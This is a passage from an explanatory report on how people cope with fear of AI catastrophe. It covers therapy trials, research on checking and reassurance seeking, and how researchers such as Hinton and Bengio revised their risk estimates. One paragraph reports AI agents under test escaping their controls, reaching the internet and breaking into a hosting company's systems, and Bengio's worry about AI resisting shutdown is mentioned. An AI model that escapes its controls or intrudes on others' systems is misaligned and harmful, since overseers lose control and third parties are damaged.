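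A therapy's name is also a poor guide to how much arguing it involves. CancerNetwork's *Blended Cognitive Behavior Therapy May Reduce Fear of Cancer Recurrence* describes a trial in which 45 patients received CBT, partly online, and 43 received usual care. The effect size was 0.76, well above ConquerFear's, but the comparison was easier because the control group got no extra therapy. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Fear of Cancer Recurrence*, a case study of one woman, van de Wal, Servaes and colleagues (2018) say the main aim of treatment was to change her thinking processes and unhelpful behaviour. This treatment was also called CBT, but it sounds much like ConquerFear.

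### A known rate and an unknown one

A doctor can tell a cancer patient how often a cancer like hers comes back, using the records of thousands of people who had the same type and stage of disease and similar treatment. If the rate is 10% and she believes it is 60%, a therapist can show her that she is mistaken. If she already believes it is 10%, he can work on her fear instead. The mother's therapist can't do either with confidence, because he has no such records for AI.

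The patient will also have scans and check-ups, which give her some information about her own case. If the cancer returns, doctors may be able to treat it, and if they can't, she can still arrange for somebody to look after her children. Someone who fears extinction has no comparable tests, and nobody would survive to look after any children she has. Her therapist is in the same danger and may have fears of his own, whereas a cancer patient's therapist usually doesn't have cancer.

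These differences mostly make disputing less suited to fear of AI, because disputing depends on evidence. A technique that doesn't need a reliable number should lose less of its effectiveness when applied to AI instead of cancer. But that is a guess based on how the therapies work, and the cancer trials can't confirm it.

The trials suggest that a reliable estimate of a risk isn't enough to end the fear of it. The patients in ConquerFear had all had curable cancers and could have asked for a recurrence rate, yet they were still frightened enough to qualify for the trial. If researchers proved that the risk from AI was exactly 4%, some people would probably still need help with their fear.

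### Saying "milk" for twenty seconds

The best-studied defusion exercise takes less than a minute. Masuda, Feinstein and colleagues tested it on 147 students in Georgia in *Cognitive Defusion Versus Thought Distraction* (2010). Each student chose a recurring negative thought about themselves that they found upsetting and believable, and reduced it to a single word, such as "idiot".

In the defusion exercise, the student first said "milk" once and noticed what it brought to mind, such as something white and cold. Then they repeated the word aloud as fast as possible for 20 seconds. Students typically found that the word lost its meaning and became only a sound. The experimenter suggested that negative thoughts are also just sounds with conventional meanings. Finally, the student repeated their own word for 30 seconds while the experimenter urged them to go faster and louder.

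Other students learned about defusion and practised on "milk" but never repeated their own word. Two groups learned to distract themselves by looking at a picture of shapes, and a fifth group read an article about the rocks of Stonehenge. Students who did the whole defusion exercise reported the largest drops in how uncomfortable and believable their thought was. Discomfort also fell in every other group, including the one that read about Stonehenge, so some relief came just from spending five minutes on something.

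Masuda's team compared defusion with distraction, and two later studies compared it with disputing. In *Cognitive defusion versus cognitive restructuring in the treatment of negative self-referential thoughts*, Deacon, Fawzy and colleagues (2011) studied people distressed by thoughts about their body shape. Participants learned either defusion or disputing and practised it at home for a week. Both groups improved substantially, though in different ways and at different times, and the benefits spread to thoughts they hadn't practised on.

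Larsson, Hooper and colleagues (2015), in *Using brief cognitive restructuring and cognitive defusion techniques*, found a clearer advantage for defusion. For five days, participants managed a negative thought by disputing it, by using defusion or without instructions. Defusion made the thought less believable and more comfortable to have than either alternative did. It also made the thought come up less often, while the frequency didn't change with disputing and rose without instructions.

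The result for believability is surprising because disputing, unlike defusion, is meant to change beliefs. Arguing with a thought may keep a person engaged with it and remind her of the evidence for it. For example, someone who spends an evening listing reasons why AI won't kill everyone has to keep thinking about how it might.

These studies provide little evidence about fear of catastrophe, however, because they lasted between a few minutes and a week and tested thoughts about the participants' own failings. A student loses nothing of value by no longer believing the insult "idiot", but "AI could kill my children" is a claim about the world, and it matters whether a parent is right to believe it. A person could repeat "doom" until it sounded like nonsense and feel better for an hour, but nobody has tested whether the relief would last once they read more news about AI.

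### Twelve weeks of each therapy

Arch, Eifert and colleagues ran a longer and more demanding comparison of the therapies these techniques come from. Disputing is part of traditional CBT, while defusion is part of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which encourages people to make room for anxiety and do what matters to them anyway. *Randomized Clinical Trial of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT) Versus Acceptance and Commitment* (2012) reports on 128 people in Los Angeles with anxiety disorders, 71 of whom were randomly assigned to CBT and 57 to ACT. Both therapies consisted of 12 weekly one-hour sessions.

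In CBT, patients tested their anxious thoughts as hypotheses, practised breathing exercises and tried to reduce their anxiety. In ACT, they examined whether their past efforts to control anxiety had worked and what problems those efforts had caused. They then practised defusion and acceptance, and chose activities that reflected their values. The therapists kept the two treatments apart. In recorded sessions, disputing and related techniques took up about 62% of the time in CBT and 5% in ACT.

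By the end of treatment, the two groups had improved about equally on every main measure, including worry and quality of life, even though patients in ACT had found their treatment less credible when they first heard it explained.

Differences appeared over the following months, as the severity of people's main disorder fell faster in the ACT group. A year after the start, those who had completed ACT had milder disorders than those who had completed CBT, while the CBT group reported a better quality of life. Both results are inconclusive, because only 85 of the 128 patients attended all 12 sessions, and more of the ACT group were getting other psychotherapy at the six-month assessment. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of acceptance- and mindfulness-based interventions*, which pooled three trials with 176 people, found no significant short-term difference between the two therapies in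 clinician-rated anxiety.

Disputing and defusion may work in overlapping ways. In *Longitudinal treatment mediation of traditional cognitive behavioral therapy*, a study of 67 patients, Arch and other colleagues measured defusion at each session and found that it changed significantly during both treatments. A person who writes down "AI will kill my children" to dispute it has already begun to treat it as a thought she can examine. That may give her some relief even if she never decides how likely it is.

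Both treatments also included exposure, in which people deliberately face what they fear. This may be one reason the results were so similar, but exposure doesn't transfer well to fear of AI. About 42% of the patients mainly had panic disorder. Someone with panic disorder who believes that a racing heart means she is about to die can run up a flight of stairs and find that she survives. Nobody can arrange a brief, safe experience of superintelligence to test a fear of it. The closest equivalent is to imagine the feared event on purpose until it becomes easier to bear, which shows a person that she can tolerate the thought but not that the thought is false. The patients most like someone who worries about AI were probably the 26 with generalised anxiety disorder, whose main problem is persistent worry. Twelve of them had CBT and 14 had ACT, too few for a useful comparison.

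### What clinicians suggest for fear of AI

Therapists have started to offer advice about AI, but they base it on experience and older theories, not on trials. *AI and Existential Dread* (Edgington and Nelson, 2026), a short opinion paper from the University of Toledo's medical college, discusses adolescents who feel worthless because AI can write and draw better than they can. Edgington and Nelson say clinicians are beginning to hear young people describe themselves as replaceable, but they present no cases of their own. They recommend ACT, because it lets a young person accept difficult thoughts and still act on her values, and narrative therapy, in which she retells her story with herself in charge of it. They also want clinicians to teach adolescents about AI's limitations and lack of consciousness.

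The first two suggestions could also suit someone afraid of extinction. The third could backfire, because a therapist who reassures a teenager that AI cannot do something may have to take it back within a year, and the teenager might then distrust the therapist's other reassurances. Whether an AI system is conscious also has little to do with whether it is dangerous.

GoodTherapy's *AI Anxiety*, an opinion article by the psychologist Walter Matweychuk, is a straightforward example of disputing. He asks readers to notice an anxious belief about AI, question whether it is realistic, helpful and supported by evidence, and replace it with a more flexible one. His examples are mostly about work. He suggests replacing "it will be awful if AI makes me obsolete" with the thought that it would be quite bad, but that layoffs have happened before. That is sensible because millions of people have lost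 a job and found another, but there is no comparable precedent for extinction.

Matweychuk also writes that most catastrophic fears about AI are "exaggerated and unprovable". If he means to include fears of extinction, calling them unprovable doesn't support his case, since nobody can prove that AI will be safe either. A therapist who says this to a patient who has read the surveys may start an argument and lose it. The patient could come away more frightened because even an expert in anxiety couldn't explain why she shouldn't be anxious.

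Other therapists focus less on whether the fear is accurate. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* collects advice that therapists and other experts gave to several publications. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that clients' fears about AI now came up regularly in her work, and that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. The psychologist Yuxin Sun links the dread to a lost sense of control and meaning, and suggests asking what one will refuse to hand over to AI. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares the dread to depression about climate change, in which people feel that something is badly wrong but that acting would be futile.

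The most useful suggestion in the Psychology Today article is to distinguish goals from values. It was meant for people who may lose their careers to machines. A student's goal might be to become a radiologist, and the value behind it might be caring for sick people, which she could do in other jobs. The distinction also applies to the fear of extinction. The mother's goal of seeing her children grow up depends on events she can't control. Being patient and affectionate with them is a value, and she can act on it this evening whether her p(doom) is 1% or 50%.

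### Whether stepping back means ignoring the warning

Critics can object that defusion removes a warning that may be accurate. If Hubinger is roughly right, fear is an appropriate response to his post, and a person who repeats "doom" until it means nothing has lost a feeling that might have made her act. Disputing a thought at least involves checking whether it is true. If it is, an honest attempt to dispute it should fail, and the failure gives her some evidence that the danger is real. Defusion works equally well on true and false thoughts, so she can't learn from its success whether the thought was true.

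Defenders of defusion reply that it leaves belief and action untouched. The mother can still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and vote for a candidate who wants to regulate AI, while being able to sleep. ACT also includes encouragement to act. Arch's therapists encouraged patients to spend less time managing their anxiety and more time doing what they valued, which may include politics for someone who values her children's safety. ConquerFear covered screening as well as thoughts, because a cancer survivor who had learned to ignore every worry about a new lump would be in danger. Severe fear can also keep people from getting tested, so a calmer patient may respond better to a real warning.

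The claim about action is therefore plausible, but saying a word quickly for 30 seconds doesn't itself give someone a reason to write to a politician. That reason has to come from the person's values, and someone who learns defusion from a short video may skip the part about values.

The claim about belief is less certain. In Masuda's and Larsson's studies, participants rated their thoughts as less believable after defusion, and in Larsson's the drop was larger than after disputing. They may have meant only that the thoughts affected them less. A student who rates "I am an idiot" at 80 out of 100 before the exercise and 50 afterwards has probably not reassessed her intelligence. But such ratings can't show whether the belief itself has weakened or only its effect. The difference matters with AI, because if the mother's estimate falls after she repeats a word for half a minute, she hasn't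 learned anything that justifies the change.

Researchers could test this by asking people for their p(doom) before and after a course of defusion. The mother can do the same by writing down her estimate before she begins. If she is calmer a month later and her estimate is still 10%, the defenders' reply holds in her case.

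## Studies of reassurance seeking and repeated news checking

A mother who writes down her estimate before therapy and looks at it again a month later can learn something from the comparison. If she reopens Hubinger's post every night to check whether the danger has grown, she will probably learn very little and may become less sure of what she already knew.

### Why the relief doesn't last

Reassurance seeking usually begins with a doubt. A mother wonders whether researchers have become more worried about AI since yesterday, so she searches, finds a calm article and relaxes. An hour later she wonders whether its writer knew about the newest model, and searches again. The relief makes her more likely to search next time, and she never finds out whether the doubt would have faded by itself.

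DT Next's *Risky loops*, an article by hospital clinicians reprinted from The New York Times, describes this pattern in people who ask chatbots about their health. Someone worried about a symptom gets one calm, plausible answer after another. Each answer briefly relieves the anxiety but strengthens the urge to ask again. Friends and relatives eventually get frustrated with the questions, which often prompts the person to seek professional help, but a chatbot keeps answering. The clinicians base this on patients they have seen, not on an experiment, so they can't say how common it is.

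A doctor can often tell a man worried about a mole that it is harmless, but the man may still ask again the following week. The mother has only weaker reassurance, such as many experts' low estimates of the risk, and the comfort it gives probably fades sooner.

Some people also find it hard to bear not knowing, even when the bad outcome is unlikely, which psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty. Two friends might both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%, and one might get on with her life while the other feels she must get the figure down to zero. The review *Impact of Media-Induced Uncertainty on Mental Health* says that people often respond to unpleasant uncertainty with repetitive negative thinking, reassurance seeking and more checking. No search can give the second friend the certainty she wants, so she has no obvious point at which to stop checking.

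### Checking a stove twenty times

Checking is one of the most common symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing thoughts they can't dismiss and repeat certain acts to relieve the distress. *What Checkers Actually Check* estimates that 50–80% of patients check, as do about 15% of the general population. Patients usually say they check to feel more certain. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt ran three experiments with 119 healthy volunteers to test whether checking makes people less certain.

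Each volunteer used a computer mouse to turn on, turn off and check three of the six rings on a virtual gas stove. In the first two experiments, they then said which rings they had checked and rated how confident they were and how vivid and detailed the memory was. Half the volunteers repeated the task about 20 times with different combinations of rings, while the other half did the same with virtual light bulbs. Everyone then checked the stove once more and answered the questions again.

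Both groups still remembered accurately which rings they had checked. But those who had kept checking the stove were much less confident in their memories, which had become vague. The light-bulb group showed no such change. The third experiment left out the first round of questions, in case these had warned the light-bulb group to pay attention, and the result was the same.

Van den Hout and Kindt think that repetition makes checking automatic. By the twentieth check, a person knows the routine so well that she hardly notices the stove knobs. She therefore remembers few details and takes her faint memory as a sign that she may have missed something.

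Later studies mostly support this. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 of them and found a large average drop in confidence (effect size 0.89). Accuracy also fell slightly (0.34), which most of the individual studies had not detected. The drop in confidence varied a good deal between studies, so a new study could find anything from a small effect to a very large one.

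The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a replication of the effect with a real stove instead of pictures of one. *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* tested people who repeatedly checked parts of their own bodies, and found no significant change in how well they remembered the last part they had checked. In *Check, check, double check*, Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues (2016) studied repeated checking sessions and suggest that memories may become less vivid and detailed each time someone checks, though they want other researchers to confirm this.

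These experiments apply best to facts the mother has already looked up. If she has read Hubinger's post 20 times, she may feel less sure that it said "within the next decade" than she did after one careful reading. She could write down the wording and consult her note, although that could turn into checking too.

These findings carry over less well to her p(doom). The volunteers were trying to remember something they had just done, and there was a right answer. Her estimate is a judgement about the future, and the evidence for it can change overnight, whereas a stove stays off until somebody turns it on. Radomsky and Alcolado came somewhat closer to her situation by having some people check a stove only in their imagination, but the questions were still about a definite object.

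*Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* reports an experiment in which people generally adjusted their checking to the difficulty of a visual judgement, but those who mistrusted their own minds did so less. This suggests why some people check at the wrong times. They might search for AI news as anxiously on a quiet day as on the day a company reports a serious accident.

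### Re-estimating p(doom) every week

Revising an estimate can serve the same purpose as rereading a post, though it looks more rational. Suppose a woman thinks, on reflection, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. Each time she estimates it, tiredness or the last thing she read typically moves her answer about three points up or down. If she does this every Sunday and the errors are random, successive answers will typically differ by about four points (3 × √2 ≈ 4.2), even if nothing has happened. She will see a rise of four points or more about nine times a year. Each rise will look like bad news and give her a reason to check again.

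There is a limit to how much her estimate should move. If she revises it only in response to evidence, and knows by the end of the ten years whether the catastrophe has happened, the squares of all her changes should add up on average to

p × (1 − p)

where p is her starting estimate. De Berker's team used the same formula to measure uncertainty. At 10% it comes to 0.09.

Suppose her estimate is 10% and she hears nothing until the last day. Nine times in ten, it then drops to zero, and the square of that change is 0.01. One time in ten, it jumps to 100%, and the square is 0.81. The average squared change is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If evidence arrives gradually, she makes many smaller changes, but their squares still add up to 0.09 on average.

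Her Sunday estimates reach that total in less than a year. The square of 4.2 percentage points is about 0.0018, and 50 of these squares add up to about 0.09. Spread evenly over ten years, the same total allows a typical weekly change of only about 1.3 points. A dramatic year could justify much larger changes. But if her estimate swings by four points every week for several years, most of that movement probably comes from her mood or what she read that day.

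### Two forecasts that moved in opposite directions

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive change throughout the year, which gives people new updates to check. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast earlier for an "automated coder", an AI system that could take over the programming at an AI company. By July the median forecast on Metaculus for "weakly general AI", a system that can pass a fixed set of tests, had moved later.

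The two changes don't contradict each other, because different people made them at different times about different kinds of AI. Neither is a forecast of whether AI will kill anyone. Still, a reader might have gone to bed frightened after opening the first page, or slept well after opening the second. A reader who opened both might have decided that one group must be wrong and looked for a third forecast to settle it.

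Arrival dates matter to a person who thinks the danger begins when a certain kind of AI appears, though perhaps less than her reaction suggests. Suppose she expects dangerous AI at the start of 2030 and thinks it will bring a 2% risk of catastrophe each year from then on. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2036 is then about 13%. If a new forecast persuades her that dangerous AI will arrive a year later, her estimate falls to about 11%. If another forecast the next month persuades her to return to the original date, her estimate goes back to 13%, and a change of two percentage points has first relieved and then frightened her.

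### News coverage and distress

Reading about a danger might make people worry, or worried people might read more about it. Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, looked for both effects by following 4,165 Americans over three years. They surveyed people a few weeks, six months and two years after the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013. The last survey began five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

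People who had followed more coverage of the bombings reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later. Two years after the bombings, those who had reported more symptoms worried more about future events. People who worried more went on to follow more coverage of the Orlando shooting and reported more stress after it. These links held after the researchers adjusted for income, education, earlier experience of violence and previous diagnoses of anxiety or depression.

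The order of the surveys makes a cycle plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to watch the news. Some people may react strongly to every disaster and also want to read about it. Worry was only weakly correlated with later news use (0.23), and alone accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much Orlando coverage people followed. The amount of Boston coverage they had followed was a better predictor (0.39), which may partly reflect habit. People who had watched more coverage of the bombings weren't clearly more worried two years later once the researchers accounted for their stress symptoms. Thompson and colleagues also added some links to their statistical model after seeing that these improved its fit.

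The same research group found that people who followed news of the Boston Marathon bombings for six or more hours a day had especially high stress. According to *It matters what you see*, this much coverage predicted acute stress more strongly than being at the site or in Boston that day. People who were already very upset may have watched the most, so the finding doesn't show that watching a bombing is worse than being near one.

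Television could show people injured in the Boston Marathon bombing, but there is no footage of human extinction caused by AI, so coverage of that risk mostly shows people talking about what AI might do. That may make it less upsetting than coverage of a bombing. But news of a bombing tapers off after a few weeks, while new AI models and new warnings come out all the time.

Research on doomscrolling, the habit of reading one bad news story after another and struggling to stop, provides even weaker evidence about cause and effect. Li and Yin (2026), in *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between doomscrolling and anxiety. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and Li and Yin rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Anxiety may lead people to doomscroll, doomscrolling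 may make them anxious, or loneliness may contribute to both.

Experiments give better evidence that mood and reading affect each other. For *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) collected volunteers' browsing histories and used a computer program to score how negative the pages were. People who had read more negative pages had slightly worse mental health, with correlations of about 0.13. The researchers then found that changing which pages people read affected their mood, and that changing their mood affected what they read. In a final study, people who saw cues about a page's likely emotional impact chose different pages and felt better.

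Kelly and Sharot's findings suggest that a frightened person may choose gloomier articles about AI than she would in a better mood, and that reading them may then make her feel worse. But they measured mood before and after short browsing sessions, and they didn't study fear of AI.

### What happens when people cut back

In two experiments, researchers found no clear sign that reading the news keeps most people anxious. They gave 457 Americans an incentive to avoid all news for a week and left 346 others alone, and the first group reported no clear improvement in feelings such as anxiety and anger. They also encouraged people in Poland to follow more news for two weeks, and those people didn't feel clearly worse.

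The American experiment tested a fairly small reduction in news reading. According to browser records, people who were supposed to avoid the news still visited about 3.9 news pages a day, compared with 5.2 in the other group. Most had read little news to begin with. A reduction this small may do nothing for an ordinary person. The experiment didn't test people who spend three hours a night on AI forecasts, who might benefit from a large reduction.

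Giving up social media has had somewhat better results. In a very large experiment, people who left Facebook or Instagram for the five weeks before the 2020 US election reported a modest improvement in a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression. In a smaller one, people who gave up four social media platforms for a week were less anxious than those who carried on. But leaving social media also removes arguments, advertisements and envy of other users, so these results can't show how much of the benefit came from seeing less bad news. Participants also knew they had given up social media, and may have expected to feel better.

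A person who spends hours checking AI news therefore has reason to try stopping for a few weeks, though it may not help. If she feels no better, something else may have been keeping her afraid.

### What therapists reported in autumn 2026

Therapists began describing this kind of worry publicly after Coxon's resignation. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who both treat anxiety, said more of their clients were anxious about AI. Rachel Wood, a Colorado therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked psychologists at an Oregon workshop whether their clients brought up existential fears about AI, and about half said yes.

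Wood's account comes from a New York Times article that also describes a patient with OCD, a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, an Arabic translation of the article, she thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She said her mind tricks her into believing that if she keeps thinking about a danger, she will somehow be safe. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that keeps pricking her whatever else she is doing.

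Her ritual seems to be the thinking itself, as she doesn't describe repeatedly opening news sites. Thinking is harder to give up than a website because she can do it anywhere. Her therapist helped by reminding her that she can't control some things and that worrying about them does no good. She also uses an app to call elected officials and ask for stronger rules on AI. Each call has an end and might slightly affect what a politician does.

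These accounts show that some people seek help for fear of AI, but not how many. Therapists see people who are already distressed, and the psychologists who attend a workshop on AI may have more clients who talk about it. Infobae, reporting on interviews by The Washington Post, quotes Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, as saying that most distress about AI concerns more immediate problems than catastrophe. The most common specific fear is losing a job.

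Jenny Matthews told CBS News that people should watch how much they read about AI, while Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association suggested learning more about it, for example by trying a free chatbot. Justin Matthews offered a way to reconcile the two, encouraging people to research AI if they are interested in how it works, but not to give in when worry is driving them to do it. Wright's suggestion probably suits people who fear an unfamiliar tool at work better than people who fear extinction, because a very capable chatbot might make the fear of extinction worse.

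### Telling checking from staying informed

According to the review of media and uncertainty, no clear line separates healthy from unhealthy information seeking. A woman who opens a forecast because she has to vote on an AI law next week is looking for something she can use. If she opens the same forecast at midnight because she can't stand not knowing, and has no decision to make, she is more likely to be seeking reassurance.

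How often someone checks the news can help show whether they are seeking reassurance, but it has to be judged against how often new information appears and why they are reading. Grace's survey of AI researchers has come out four times since 2016, so someone who looks for its latest result every day will almost never find a new one. A journalist who covers AI, however, may have good reason to read about it all day. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America publishes questions that clinicians can ask patients who use chatbots, including how often and at what times of day they use them, whether they keep returning to the same topics, and what they get from it. People can ask themselves the same questions about AI news.

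Before she opens a page, she could also write down what she wants to know and what she would do with each possible answer. For example, she might look up whether a safety bill has reached a vote so that she can call her representative if it has. If she can't think of any answer that would change her estimate or her plans, she has little reason to look. If she finds the answer and immediately wants a second source for something she didn't doubt, she has probably begun to check.

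Someone who stops checking will usually feel worse at first, because she no longer gets the brief relief. For people with obsessive thoughts who use chatbots, the clinicians in DT Next suggest a "speed bump", in which the user instructs the chatbot in advance to withhold reassurance and encourage her to stay with the distress until it passes. A husband could agree to do the same when his wife asks for the fourth time that evening whether the experts are exaggerating. He could answer new questions but decline to repeat what he has already told her.

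Professional help makes sense when worry or checking regularly disrupts sleep, work or time with other people, or when someone has tried to stop and can't. Psychiatric criteria for OCD give more than an hour a day as an example of time-consuming obsessions and rituals, but a person who spends less time on them can also need help if they cause great distress. A therapist can use techniques like those in the cancer trials to help someone check less, even if Hubinger's estimate is right. Anyone who begins to think about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency services immediately.

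## Public accounts of AI researchers who changed their estimates

A reader who has cut down on AI news will probably still hear when a famous researcher changes his estimate. The old and new figures often describe different events or deadlines, as did the two that headlines gave for Christiano in 2023. The change can still seem like better evidence than another headline, because the researcher already knew the main arguments. The table lists changes that three well-known researchers, one of their reviewers and two people on a forum have described in public. A blank cell means the person gave no figure or no reason.

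| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Outcome and time limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | About 5% (April 2021) | Over 10% (May 2022) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Over 10% (May 2022) | "Double-digit" (November 2025) | Perhaps only the definition changed: now the loss of humanity's whole future, with no date | |
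| Rohin Shah | 3% | About 4% | Catastrophe by 2070 through Carlsmith's six steps | He had set one step too low |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% (2023) | 10–20% (October 2026) | AI wiping out humanity, in the later case within a few decades | Faster progress, and AI that can act (he gave these for an earlier arrival date) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% (9 September 2026) | 10–20% (later that month) | Only the definition changed: first everyone dead within ten years, then "catastrophic harm" | |
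| Yoshua Bengio | | | Catastrophe from very powerful AI, no date. Despair around 2023, much more hope by January 2026 | A design for AI without goals of its own |
| Yoshua Bengio | | | Loss of control over AI, no date. Hope in January 2026, alarm by September | |
| Commenter on a forum | About 30% | About 25% (2023) | "p(doom)", undefined | Governments took AI seriously |
| Writer on a forum | 3.38% | 17.42% (a year later) | Existential risk from AI | New probabilities for some of 11 claims |

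### Hinton's 10%

Hinton left Google in 2023 and that year put the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 10%. In October 2026 he told The Guardian that the chance of extinction within the next few decades was 10–20%, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology site. He came closest to explaining the rise in an April 2025 CBS interview, described in PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* (2025). He said that AI had "developed even faster than I thought" and that the agents companies now had were more dangerous than AI that only answers questions, because agents can do things in the world.

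Whether faster progress justifies doubling an estimate depends on the estimate's deadline. Suppose that in 2023 he gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the period he had in mind, and a 25% chance of wiping us out if it did, for a total of 10%. If faster progress raises the first figure to 80%, the total doubles to 20%. But if he had no deadline in mind and already thought superintelligence was 95% likely to arrive eventually, faster progress alone could raise his estimate from 10% to only about 10.5%. He would need another reason to go higher, such as that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, or that agents are harder to control than chatbots. Both are plausible, and the second is close to what he said.

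Hinton's timeline has changed much more than his probability estimate. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that he used to expect 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. A 10% risk spread evenly over 40 years is about 0.26% a year. Spread over ten years, it is about 1.05% a year, four times as much. A reader who hears that Hinton "still says 10%" could therefore miss the shorter timeline, which is the most alarming part of his current view. The report treats these as dates for the catastrophe itself, but he gave similar dates in 2025 for the arrival of superintelligence and may have meant that again.

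The event he is estimating keeps changing too. In an interview that Fortune quotes, he put the chance that AI will "take over" at 10–20% and called this a "wild guess". NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that in late September 2026 he gave the same range for "catastrophic harm" and described it as a gut feeling. In October he gave it for extinction. Taken literally, the three estimates would mean that nearly every AI catastrophe kills everybody, which he surely doesn't believe.

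Hinton's best-known remarks came on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. Victoria Derbyshire asked whether he agreed with Hubinger that the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years was above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that we have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than us, and that we don't know what is going to happen. He said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", without repeating Hubinger's "more than", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. When Derbyshire repeated back to him that 10% was not unreasonable, he said yes.

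He also said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can estimate the risk, because it's unclear how he could then know that 1% is wrong. He may mean that nobody can justifiably be nearly sure that things will go well. Deep uncertainty does count against that kind of confidence, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 5% or 40%.

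Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, attacked the figure that autumn. In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), he complains, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He's right, but his own claim that there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 has no more scientific support than the figure he attacked. Hinton replied that nobody can calculate such a risk, and that Huang wants to sell chips. Their estimates conflict less than their tone suggests, because Huang's only covers the years to 2030, while Hinton's covers decades. Someone could think the risk before 2030 is negligible and still expect a 15% chance of extinction by 2060.

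In October Hinton told The Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything with his number, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. If somebody told you that a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, you wouldn't get in. Harford retells a story from a book by Véliz about an astrologer whose king secretly planned to execute him. When asked to foretell his own death, the astrologer saved himself by saying he would die three days before the king. Hinton's purpose is more public-spirited, but a number he picks to convey seriousness works equally well whether he privately believes 8% or 30%, so we shouldn't read much into its change from 10% to 10–20%.

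In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their controls, reached the internet and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton called what agents can now do a "stark warning", but his estimate afterwards was the same range he had already given for a takeover.

A researcher may keep the same estimate after an alarming incident because she already expected something like it, though it could also mean the number is only a slogan. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that we should already be as worried as we will feel once we can see advanced AI up close. Dangers feel more real when we meet them. Someone who fully expected agents to break out of a test one day has little reason to raise her estimate when it happens, but someone who had thought such escapes were science fiction should raise hers, perhaps by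 a lot.

### Bengio's hope and alarm

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is the clearest case of an eminent researcher becoming calmer. In January 2026 he told Fortune that three years earlier he had been desperate and had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, a Romanian account of the interview, reports that his confidence in humanity's future had risen by a large margin over the previous year, though he gave no percentages.

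Bengio attributed the change to a line of research at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, rather than to a single discovery. Most companies train AI to achieve goals, and he fears that such systems may develop hidden motives or resist being switched off. LawZero is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would only try to understand the world and give honest answers with probabilities attached. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), it would have no aims of its own and no incentive to persuade or please anyone. It could also act as an independent check on more powerful systems.

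If Bengio is right that such a system is possible, how much that should lower anyone's estimate depends mostly on whether companies would adopt it. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if companies go on building ordinary agents and 3% if they use a safe design, and that LawZero's work raises the chance of having a safe design in time from 20% to 80%. If companies would adopt a working design half the time, that work lowers the overall risk from about 27% to 19%. If they would adopt it one time in ten, the risk falls only from about 29% to 28%. Bengio concedes that most of the leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents because they want quick profits, and that people could misuse even a safe method.

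So his reason supports a big change in one belief, that the technical problem has a solution, and a much smaller change in the frightening one, that AI will cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, leaves a similar question open when he tells CBS News that the probability of something bad is very low if companies build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. A listener who wants reassurance can focus on the first half of that statement, but the total risk also depends on how likely companies are to get it right. If the risk were 1% for the right way and 50% for the wrong way, the total would be about 6% if companies were 90% likely to get it right, and just over 25% if they were 50% likely to.

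Bengio was also judging his own project. He has seen the work from the inside, which is a reason to take him seriously. But people who start research programmes tend to believe in them, and early results are vague enough to leave room for hope. I would be more convinced by a prototype that his critics had tried and failed to corrupt.

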